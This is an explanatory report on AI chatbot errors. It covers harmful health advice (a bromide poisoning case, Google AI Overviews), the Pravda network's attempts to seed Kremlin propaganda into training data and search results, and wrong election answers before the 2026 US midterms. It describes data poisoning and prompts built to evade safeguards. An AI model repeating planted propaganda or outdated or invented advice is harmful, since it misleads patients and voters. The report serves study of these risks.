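Houston (2026) reports in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of the answers in a test of five chatbots were "highly problematic". If a fifth of the answers given to the health workers were false, their chance of making a bad decision would be about 24% (0.2 × 0.587 + 0.8 × 0.153), using the overall rates of bad decisions after false and true answers. Slightly more than half of those bad decisions would come from rejecting true answers. Halving the number of false answers would lower the chance of a bad decision only to about 20%, whereas using Health-Dept-Bot would lower it to about 9%, even with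 a fifth of the answers still false.

This is only an illustration, since it combines an error rate from one test with behaviour from another, and the estimate for Health-Dept-Bot is imprecise. A health worker who rejects a correct answer may also have an equally good plan of their own. But it shows how a chatbot that makes fewer errors could still lead to more bad decisions than one whose users can tell when to ignore it.

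### When advice helps

Good advice from a machine sometimes improves people's choices. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, ran a randomised trial with 600 people in Germany. Each participant read a real patient's own description of their symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and chose again.

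Ada raised the share of correct choices from 53.2% to 64.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from cases people could treat at home, where correct choices rose from 13.1% to 36.9%. ChatGPT made no overall difference (54.8% before and 54.2% after). In cases people could treat at home, it halved correct choices from 16.3% to 8.1%, because it made some people more cautious. It may have helped in emergencies, where correct choices rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, but there were too few emergencies to rule out chance.

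The researchers had typed the full description into both systems, so nobody could leave out a symptom as participants did in the Oxford trial. ChatGPT still did not improve people's choices. In interviews, Kopka and colleagues found that people who received long lists of possible illnesses, or advice that contradicted their own view, sometimes gave up and decided to see a doctor quickly. One had been fairly sure the problem was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first.

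Many people also resisted bad advice. Of the 36 who had chosen correctly and then saw wrong advice from ChatGPT, 22 kept their choice, as did 21 of 29 with Ada. An audit of the answers would have counted all of this advice as errors, though most of it did not change people's choices.

AI advice can help doctors too. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), it led them to correct between 35.4% and 47.2% of the diagnoses they had initially got wrong. For every senior doctor in the study, these corrections outweighed the cases where the advice turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. Doctors know enough to judge a suggestion, so the result may not carry over to patients.

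### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-documented case of someone harmed after consulting a chatbot about diet. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he said he took no medicines or supplements. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water the staff offered him.

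His blood test gave a chloride level of 126, well above the normal maximum of 108, although his sodium was normal. This suggested bromide, because a common laboratory method counts bromide as chloride. After talking to poison control specialists, the doctors concluded that he probably had bromism, a form of poisoning that was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His bromide level turned out to be 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the normal maximum.

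As he improved, the man explained that he had read about the harm table salt can do, and noticed that all the advice he could find was about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, so he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride, the other element in salt. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He recovered over three weeks in hospital and was still well, without medication, two weeks after he left.

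Hospital tests confirmed the poisoning, but the only evidence that ChatGPT played a part is the patient's own account, given as he recovered from psychosis. The doctors had no access to his conversation and wrote that they would never know for certain what ChatGPT had told him. Based on the dates, they think he used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

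The answer the man received may well have been true. Eichenberger and colleagues suspect that it concerned some other purpose, such as cleaning, for which bromide can replace chloride. In that case, ChatGPT neither confabulated nor repeated an error, and the harm came from applying a true statement about chemistry to food. An accuracy check might not flag such an answer, but asking what he wanted the substitute for could have prevented the poisoning. If ChatGPT did recommend bromide as a seasoning, the answer was false and dangerous.

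He was also an unusual user who distilled his own water, kept to an extremely restrictive diet, and lacked vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate. Someone so determined to experiment might have found bromide without a chatbot, and one case cannot show how often this happens. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that OpenAI responded in 2025 that it was working to reduce such risks and training its products to encourage people to seek professional advice.

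### Health errors in Google's AI Overviews

In January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* reported on an investigation that found false or misleading health information in some of Google's AI Overviews. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*, experts said this was the opposite of the correct advice and could leave patients less able to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery. Advice to eat less fat is common and often sensible, so the system may have applied it to patients for whom it is wrong.

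Another overview answered a search for the normal range of liver blood tests with many numbers, without adjusting for sex, ethnicity or nationality. Each number might have been correct for somebody, but a seriously ill person could have compared their result with the wrong range, decided they were healthy and skipped a follow-up appointment. The Guardian also found errors about cancer tests for women that could have led people to dismiss real symptoms.

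Google first responded that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice, according to Briefly's *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm*. Links to good sources offer little protection when few people open them. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reports that Google then removed the overviews for some searches about liver tests. Google would not comment on individual removals, but said it acts when overviews lack context. Slightly reworded searches could still bring the overviews up, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

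The promised recommendation to seek expert advice was also easy to miss. Gregory's follow-up, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found that Google was playing down its warnings that the medical advice might be wrong. According to an Irish Examiner article with the same title, Google did not dispute that the disclaimers were missing when people first saw the advice, or that they appeared below it in smaller, lighter type.

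The Guardian's examples came to light after health charities and professionals raised concerns, so they don't show how often overviews make such errors. None of them includes a patient who changed their diet or missed an appointment because of one. Such patients would be hard to find. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health guidance harms someone, no record of it exists outside the platform and the user has nowhere to report it. Without such a record, the doctors who treated the man with bromism couldn't check what ChatGPT had told him.

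In November 2026, 115 British health charities and other organisations signed an open letter about AI health information, according to the Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information*. Liver UK (2026), one of the signatories, says the letter asks the government for safety standards and for proper monitoring of how AI-generated information affects patients.

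## Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda in chatbot answers

Governments sometimes want people to get false answers, and they can afford to publish web pages that might produce them. The most discussed example is the Pravda network ("pravda" is Russian for "truth"), a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages.

### A network with few readers

VIGINUM, the French agency that watches for foreign disinformation, exposed the Pravda network in 2024 and traced it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. The European Union imposed sanctions on Tigerweb and its founder in 2025, according to *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. The network's sites only republish posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels and articles from state media such as RT, which software translates.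 *Link by link* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, puts the total at 87 sites and more than 5.8 million articles.

Hardly anyone reads the pro-Russian network's sites, according to the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. At least half of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, their front pages sometimes did not scroll, and the machine translation left obvious errors, such as "BRIKS" for the BRICS group.

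The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network probably publishes for machines, such as the programs that collect text for search engines and for training large language models (LLMs). It called this tactic "LLM grooming". Its main evidence is that the network publishes an enormous amount and tries to rank well in search engines, but makes almost no effort to appeal to human readers. It also says that the network began in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. The timing is weak evidence, though, because the same report elsewhere dates the network to early 2022, and ISD dates it to 2014.

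The network may have other motives. The American Sunlight Project suggests that it may simply want to saturate the web, since people tend to believe claims they meet repeatedly. DFRLab points out that reposting helps sanctioned Russian outlets reach readers abroad. The network may also publish millions of articles partly to impress its funders. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

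In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Russian officials had therefore heard the idea of influencing chatbots, but his remark does not show that Tigerweb was acting on it.

People have helped the Pravda network by linking to its articles. ISD found 919 outside websites that had linked to a Pravda article in the year to July 2025. It reviewed one page from each of the 303 that published in English, and 81% of those pages treated the article as a credible source. They included pages from The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. Search engines count links as a sign of quality, so even a page that criticises a Pravda article can make it easier for a chatbot to find. The citation in Cureus helped bixonimania in a similar way.

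### Propaganda in training text

Pravda's articles could affect a chatbot by entering its training text or appearing in its web searches. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network in Common Crawl's web archive. The archive held 37 Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 in English a year later. One monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so 40,000 articles would be 0.002% of it. Developers filter the archive and remove duplicates before training, and Pravda's articles are mostly duplicates.

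DFRLab then tested whether a model had memorised any state propaganda. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with no post-training, the opening sentence of a January 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times before the model's cut-off date.

Although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from "Reliable Russian News", part of a different Russian operation, the model could not reproduce any that DFRLab tried. It also could not reproduce pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that distribute state media under other names. Those pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run, so the archive saved empty pages. The model could still reproduce a press release from Chinese state television that the same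 firms had circulated in plain text.

DFRLab could not run the test on Pravda itself because the Llama model's training text ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab's prediction that the articles in Common Crawl will "almost certainly skew" future answers is therefore still a guess. Even if a model can reproduce an article from its first sentence, it won't necessarily answer that the article's claim is true when a user asks.

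There is better evidence that Chinese state media have influenced training text. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) cites a May 2026 Nature study of a widely used open training dataset. The study found that almost a quarter of the dataset's content about Chinese political leaders and institutions overlapped substantially with the phrasing of state-coordinated media.

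### A third of answers, or one in twenty

In March 2025, the company NewsGuard published an audit of ten chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. The chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of answers and were inconclusive in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

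NewsGuard sells reliability ratings for news sites. At the time of the audit, it also launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations, so it profits when AI companies worry about propaganda. This financial interest is a reason to look closely at its methods, but not to dismiss its results.

Some of NewsGuard's claims go further than its evidence. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that 3.6 million Pravda articles were "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". The American Sunlight Project's report gives the same number as a rough estimate of how many articles the network publishes in a year, extrapolated from the output of ten sites over 48 hours. Neither the estimate nor NewsGuard's audit shows how many of the articles a chatbot has ever used.

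Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates in April 2025. They put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three were about famous claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The other five were about claims that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

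Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. The chatbots linked to a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), but only four of these used the link to support the falsehood. None of the questions about famous claims produced a Pravda link. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda because the narrower questions fell into data voids.

The share of answers with Pravda links varied widely between chatbots. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 such answers, more than a quarter of its total. ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to Pravda.

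Data voids explain these links well, but they don't explain most of the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 and never linked to Pravda. Its errors may have come from other web pages, its training text or confabulation. Alyukov and colleagues think confabulation is unlikely, partly because several chatbots supported the same false claims. But they had told the chatbots to answer yes or no, so any two that got a question wrong would give the same wrong answer.

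An earlier audit also found many false answers but few propaganda sources. In October 2023, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues questioned three chatbots about the war in Ukraine for *Stochastic lies* (2024). Perplexity's answers did not fully match experts' answers in 36% of cases, although fewer than 1% of its references were to sites directly affiliated with the Kremlin. Some mismatches concerned the number of Russian deaths, on which estimates vary widely. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that chatbots may also take a false claim from an article that debunks it and leave out the debunking.

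The number of links cannot show whether Pravda was in the training text, because a model has no page to cite when it repeats something it learned in training. But DFRLab found that Common Crawl held just 37 Pravda articles in November 2024, so the chatbots that NewsGuard and Alyukov et al. tested the following spring could hardly have learned much from the network through that archive. If Pravda affected their answers, it probably did so mainly through live search.

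The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. Sadeghi and Blachez also say that Pravda reaches chatbots through the pages the chatbots retrieve, which works best on subjects that few other pages cover. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets these data voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes nearly everything will fill many voids without targeting them. In either case, the chatbot's false answer combines disinformation with a retrieval error, as the hot dog ranking did.

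### Why the counts differ

NewsGuard tests chatbots only on false claims that are already spreading, and many of these are obscure. Alyukov and colleagues included three famous claims that journalists had thoroughly debunked, which lowered their average error rate. But the choice of claims cannot explain the whole gap. The five questions from NewsGuard's report produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those questions, their error rate would have been only 13%.

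The wording of the questions probably matters more. In a later audit, NewsGuard tested each claim with a neutral prompt, a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious prompt written to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions and criticised the March audit for using prompts designed to evade safety filters.

In *Talking points*, a study for ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) measured how the wording of questions about the war in Ukraine affected 300 answers from four chatbots. The chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% to biased ones and 24% to malicious ones. One malicious prompt asked for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks in Europe. Searching for such sources naturally turns up Russian ones, so part of the increase comes from chatbots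 doing what the user asked. Only two links in the 300 answers led to Pravda sites.

The two teams also scored answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues recorded only whether an answer confirmed the false claim, so about ten answers passed even though they presented Pravda's story as one side of "conflicting reports", which could leave a reader unsure about something that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard counted as failures some answers that flagged the claim as disinformation, but The Decoder's breakdown shows that NewsGuard had a separate category for such answers. Because NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its scoring rules, outsiders cannot check how it used the category.

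Answers to neutral questions best show what a curious person will read. Leading questions are closer to what someone will ask after hearing the lie elsewhere and believing it. Results from malicious prompts mostly show how useful a chatbot would be to a propagandist, so an average of all three doesn't describe the answers any particular user would get.

### Fewer refusals and more false answers

NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news, not all of which come from governments. In its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to live web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events.

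The chatbots also debunked more claims in 2025, as The Decoder points out; the other figures imply a rise from 51% to 65%. Excluding refusals, 26% of answers were false in 2024 (18 out of 69) and 35% in 2025. If the chatbots had stopped refusing but kept the 2024 error rate, false answers would have risen from 18% to 26%, about half of the actual increase. The rest came from a higher error rate, perhaps because the questions they had previously refused were harder.

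One month's audit is weak evidence of a trend, though. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), eleven chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time, one month before the 35% figure. In June, chatbots repeated a false claim or failed to respond 40% of the time. Israel and Iran were at war that month, and NewsGuard (2025) noted that reliable reports were often scarcer or slower to appear than false ones. The war had created a temporary data void, much like the one after the Sutherland Springs shooting. In January 2026, the share of false answers was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That round used only ten claims, so a few difficult ones could change the result considerably.

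### NPR's comparison with search engines

People who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine, which can also return propaganda. None of these audits compared chatbots with search engines, so they could not show whether chatbots had made matters worse. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, made that comparison with NewsGuard's help.

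NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, along with its fact checks. The researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?") about each narrative, and left out malicious prompts. In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all of which could search the web. NPR collected search results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and AI summaries from the first three.

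NPR checked whether each AI answer gave a direct, accurate reply or challenged the false premise at the start, whether it accurately analysed the premise or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR classed an answer as a debunk if it met all three criteria and as a complete failure if it met none. It called the rest "muddled" and counted them as a kind of failure too.

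The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. In June, for example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview corrected the premise.

Meta AI did worse on a story about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after being treated there. It attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a fake video in the magazine's name. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that a caveat is better than nothing, but not much of an excuse when it comes after so much repeated disinformation.

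To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A page of search results failed if every relevant link uncritically repeated the falsehood, so one good link was enough to pass. The chatbots still failed less often, even though this standard was generous to the search engines. They cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as those outlets appeared in search results, so they probably did better because of how they used their sources, not because they found better ones.

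Taken together, the AI summaries debunked most of the narratives, but they failed to challenge a falsehood more often than the search results did. Google's summaries debunked the narratives most of the time, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, while Bing showed one for fewer than half, so Bing's result is based on a small number of answers.

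Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. DuckDuckGo made similar points. If the questions are rare, fewer people see false answers, but anyone who does ask is just as likely to get one. Microsoft said that its summaries were based on search results and encouraged users to check the sources. Its search engine no longer produces summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent it, but this may not prevent false answers about new stories.

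State-aligned media appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones, so questionable sources may have harmed its answers in particular. A data void, where a subject has few good sources, could also explain this correlation, because such subjects are both harder to answer and more likely to yield bad links. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again and summarise it, because the second answer is usually better.

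In NewsGuard's July 2026 audit of pro-China claims, the chatbots gave false answers to 24% of neutral and leading questions in English. This is close to the quarter that they failed to debunk in the test NPR reported, although NPR's headline says they did "surprisingly well" and NewsGuard's own reports usually have an alarmed tone.

### Language and subject

In that July audit, Lin and Blachez also asked the 11 chatbots the same questions in Mandarin. The questions covered ten false claims, five about Taiwan and five about Western countries. Across neutral and leading questions, 24% of answers were false in English and 33% in Mandarin. For example, Mistral's chatbot answered in English that there was no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In Mandarin, it confirmed the story and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency.

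Lin and Blachez also broke down the false answers by subject:

| Subject of the claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

The subject made more difference than the language. English speakers who asked about Taiwan got more false answers than Mandarin speakers who asked about the West. Lin and Blachez think this is because few international outlets report on local news in Taiwan, which leaves Chinese state media to supply many of the sources. In other words, it is another data void. (The two Mandarin figures average slightly less than the reported 33%, so one of the numbers may be a little off.)

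The rate of false answers also varied by chatbot. DeepSeek, the only Chinese one, gave false answers 30% of the time in English and 50% in Mandarin. ChatGPT had the lowest combined rate, at 13%. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi all did slightly better in Mandarin than in English. Some of the versions NewsGuard lists as tested are very old, including Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which may have raised the averages.

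*AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier NewsGuard audit in seven languages, the failure rate exceeded 50% in both Russian and Chinese, counting questions the chatbots did not answer. Maristany de las Casas, by contrast, found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, with chatbots citing Russian state-linked sources in 9 to 12 of the 60 answers in each language. Language therefore seems to matter mainly when a government controls much of what people publish in it.

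The study in Nature supports this. According to NPR, it found that models answered questions about China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English, and that the same pattern held for other countries with little media freedom. An answer can be favourable without containing a false statement, so counting errors would miss much of this influence. Lin and Blachez looked for stock propaganda phrases, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", and found them in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones.

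### Fact checks and stored notes

If data voids are the main weakness, good articles should help. Wack's working paper, as NPR summarises it, found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers on the same claims once the articles are in its training text. Adding them would take months, so it would help little with a story that spreads within a week. Chatbots can find fact checks much sooner through live search, even in other languages. Caulfield described conspiracy theories for which the only debunk was in Turkish, which the chatbot found and summarised. But Full Fact's tests showed that a fact check on the web does not always change the answer.

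Information about the user can also influence which sources a chatbot chooses. Many chatbots store notes from earlier conversations and add them to the model's input later. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested the effect of such notes on six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles, one of which contained a false claim or conspiracy theory.

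In some runs, Hagar added a note that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. The note raised the share of answers citing the false article by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Most of the increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited the article in 24% of its answers without the note and 54% with it. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, cited it slightly less often with the note, and the three OpenAI models never cited it.

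The Claude models usually cited about seven of the ten articles per answer, and the OpenAI models about three. Citing more articles gave Claude more chances to include the false one. But even three picked at random would have included it 30% of the time, so the OpenAI models must have avoided it somehow.

A chatbot can cite an article without endorsing it. The note also combined distrust of the media with an interest in a particular theory, so either could have caused the change. Hagar did not test state propaganda, but the same thing could plausibly happen with it. If a person told a chatbot that they no longer trusted Western newspapers, some models might show them more Russian sources on the war in Ukraine.

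### Visits and beliefs

None of these studies measured whether a chatbot's answer changed anyone's beliefs, and it isn't clear that anyone has measured this for state propaganda. The researchers typed the questions themselves, so they did not learn how often real users ask them. Alyukov and colleagues think users will rarely see such falsehoods, because a user would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail.

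Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last three months of 2025. The figures for the individual sites, which are SimilarWeb traffic estimates, add up to slightly less, between 278,000 and 298,000. RT received about 98,000 of these visits, a tiny number compared with its 123 million page views. Fewer than 5,000 went to Pravda's main site.

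Nearly half of the visits went to RIA Novosti and Lenta.ru, whose readers are mostly in Russia, so many of the visitors may have been Russians looking for ordinary news. A visit also does not show that the reader believed the page, or even that the chatbot recommended it. Most of the answers in which Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links did not support the false claim.

Chatbots might even reduce belief in state propaganda overall. A person who read on Telegram that Ukraine bombed the monastery, and then asked any of the six chatbots why, would have learned that Russia did it. An experiment could test this by showing people a false story from a state-backed source, randomly assigning them to ask a chatbot, use a search engine or do neither, and asking a few weeks later what they believed.

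## Wrong answers to voters before the 2026 US midterms

Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, researchers and journalists asked chatbots the kinds of questions voters ask. Some answers gave outdated deadlines or made-up details, and others relied on political websites that pose as local newspapers. As far as anyone knows, Americans run these websites, but the sites get into chatbots' answers the same way Russian or Chinese propaganda does.

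### How often the answers were wrong

Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm, tested seven products on real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). They were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode, a chatbot inside its search engine. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's 2 November story on the study, 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, fewer than half of the faulty ones, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

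About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If every product answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. The overall rate of 13.9% is therefore far below Claude's and about twice the average for those four.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, which lets software send questions straight to a model, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. This could matter a lot, because the system prompt in the consumer app can include instructions to search the web or send voters to an official site. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API answers with its web answers and found them comparable, but outsiders can't check this internal comparison unless IFPG publishes the pairs of answers. Meta made much the same objection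 in 2024 to the tests in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, in which Meta's Llama 2 model answered that Californians could vote by text message.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for ISD by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), gives more detail about the errors. In June, the researchers put 20 questions about each of ten states to six models, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions for each state were about how to vote. The researchers consulted current and former election officials to make sure that voters really ask such questions, then compared each answer with one they had compiled from official sources.

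In English, 71% of the answers about voting procedure were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. Dewey Square also found ChatGPT much more reliable than Claude. But de la Fuente and colleagues, like Dewey Square, tested both through an API, so they don't answer Anthropic's objection. They asked each question only once. They also chose the states partly because the rules there had recently changed, so the error rate is probably higher than it would be for the whole country.

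Answers in Spanish were worse than those in English. Only 55% were accurate and complete, mostly because the models left out more exceptions and deadlines. On whether people can vote by mail in a given state, 77% of the English answers were complete, compared with 42% of the Spanish ones.

The Washington Post asked six chatbots to make voter guides and reviewed about 3,000 of them. In 48% of cases, the chatbot failed to find which congressional district an address was in. When it did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, so about 11% of all the guides named the wrong one (0.52 × 0.22). Some of these errors may have come from old maps, because states such as Texas and California had redrawn their districts since the previous election. Wilkins (2026), in the Futurism article *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, misreads the 48% as "a nearly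 48-percent error rate". A guide with no district isn't false, though the voter can't learn from it which House candidates are on the ballot.

Other tests produced very different error rates because they asked different questions. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). CyberScoop reports that in *AI and Elections*, a test of ChatGPT and Google's AI by the nonprofit States United, factual error rates fell from 6.9% and 8.2% in 2025 to zero in 2026. The 2026 round covered Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. The zero shows only that the chatbots answered States United's questions correctly, since Arizona was one of the worst states in the ISD study, which included questions about obscure rules. ChatGPT also gave incomplete lists of the candidates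 in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time, which could mislead voters even if every name listed was correct.

### Old rules and invented details

In many of the errors in the ISD study, chatbots gave rules that used to be correct. DeepSeek's model gave 2024 election dates 15 times and placed the current election in 2025 in 36 answers. Election offices contribute to these retrieval errors by leaving old pages and PDFs online, and de la Fuente and colleagues advise them to check their sites for outdated material.

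In Arizona, such an error could stop someone's vote from being counted. When officials there can't match the signature on a postal ballot, the voter has a few days to confirm it. Five of the six models gave the deadline as five business days after the election, but a temporary law had changed it to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. For the November election, the models' answer implied a deadline of Tuesday 10 November, but the real one was Sunday 8 November, so a voter who relied on that answer and called on Monday would have been too late.

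Other outdated answers were less dangerous because they made voting sound harder than it was. All six models told Pennsylvanians, in at least one language, that officials could reject a postal ballot just because the date on its envelope was missing or wrong, a rule a court had ended in 2025. A voter who believed this would probably just have dated the envelope carefully. In Minnesota, models often said the witness for an absentee ballot had to be a notary or a registered Minnesota voter, though any adult US citizen has been allowed since 2024, so a voter who couldn't find such a witness might have given up.

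In Dewey Square's example from Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines for the state's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, which could cause voters to miss them. Michigan also lets people register in person at a clerk's office through Election Day, so anyone who missed the earlier deadline could still have voted if they had learned of this in time.

The source of an error is not always obvious. Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, a Wednesday. De la Fuente and colleagues classified this as inaccurate rather than outdated, but the 2025 elections were on 4 November, so the model may have attached the new year to an old date. When The Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a guide for a Missouri voter, the chatbot included a Senate race that was not taking place. It could have found a page from 2024, when Missouri elected a senator, or it could have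 confabulated the race because most election guides include one for the Senate.

No study seems to have measured how often chatbots confabulated voting rules. The closest figure is ISD's 6% rate of inaccurate answers, which covers invented requirements, deadlines, documents and contacts, but also rules that a model oversimplified or may have taken from another state. For example, several models suggested that anyone could return another person's ballot, which is legal in some states and a crime in others.

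Answers without citations were much worse than the rest. Only a third of them were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models probably hadn't searched the web for these answers.

Searching helps only if the pages it finds are accurate, though. The false information in The Washington Post's guides usually came from other AI-generated websites. One model may have confabulated a detail that a website then published. When a second model retrieves that detail, it makes a retrieval error.

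How a voter words a question also affects whether the answer mentions an exception. Utah asks people to write four digits from an identity document on their postal ballots, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked about the digits, chatbots explained this in 10 of 12 answers. Voters who have never heard of the rule can ask only broader questions about voting by mail. Of 36 answers to such questions, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the alternative.

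The models handled well-known false claims about elections much better. De la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about topics like voting by noncitizens and tampering with voter rolls. In English, the models rejected the false premise in 91% of answers and affirmed it in about 1%. Journalists have checked many of these claims, whereas few people write about Arizona's signature deadline. The models did worse on less specific fears. Five of the six failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. Some hedging was reasonable, because officials had thrown out the result of a 2018 House election there over this practice.

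### Political sites that pose as local news

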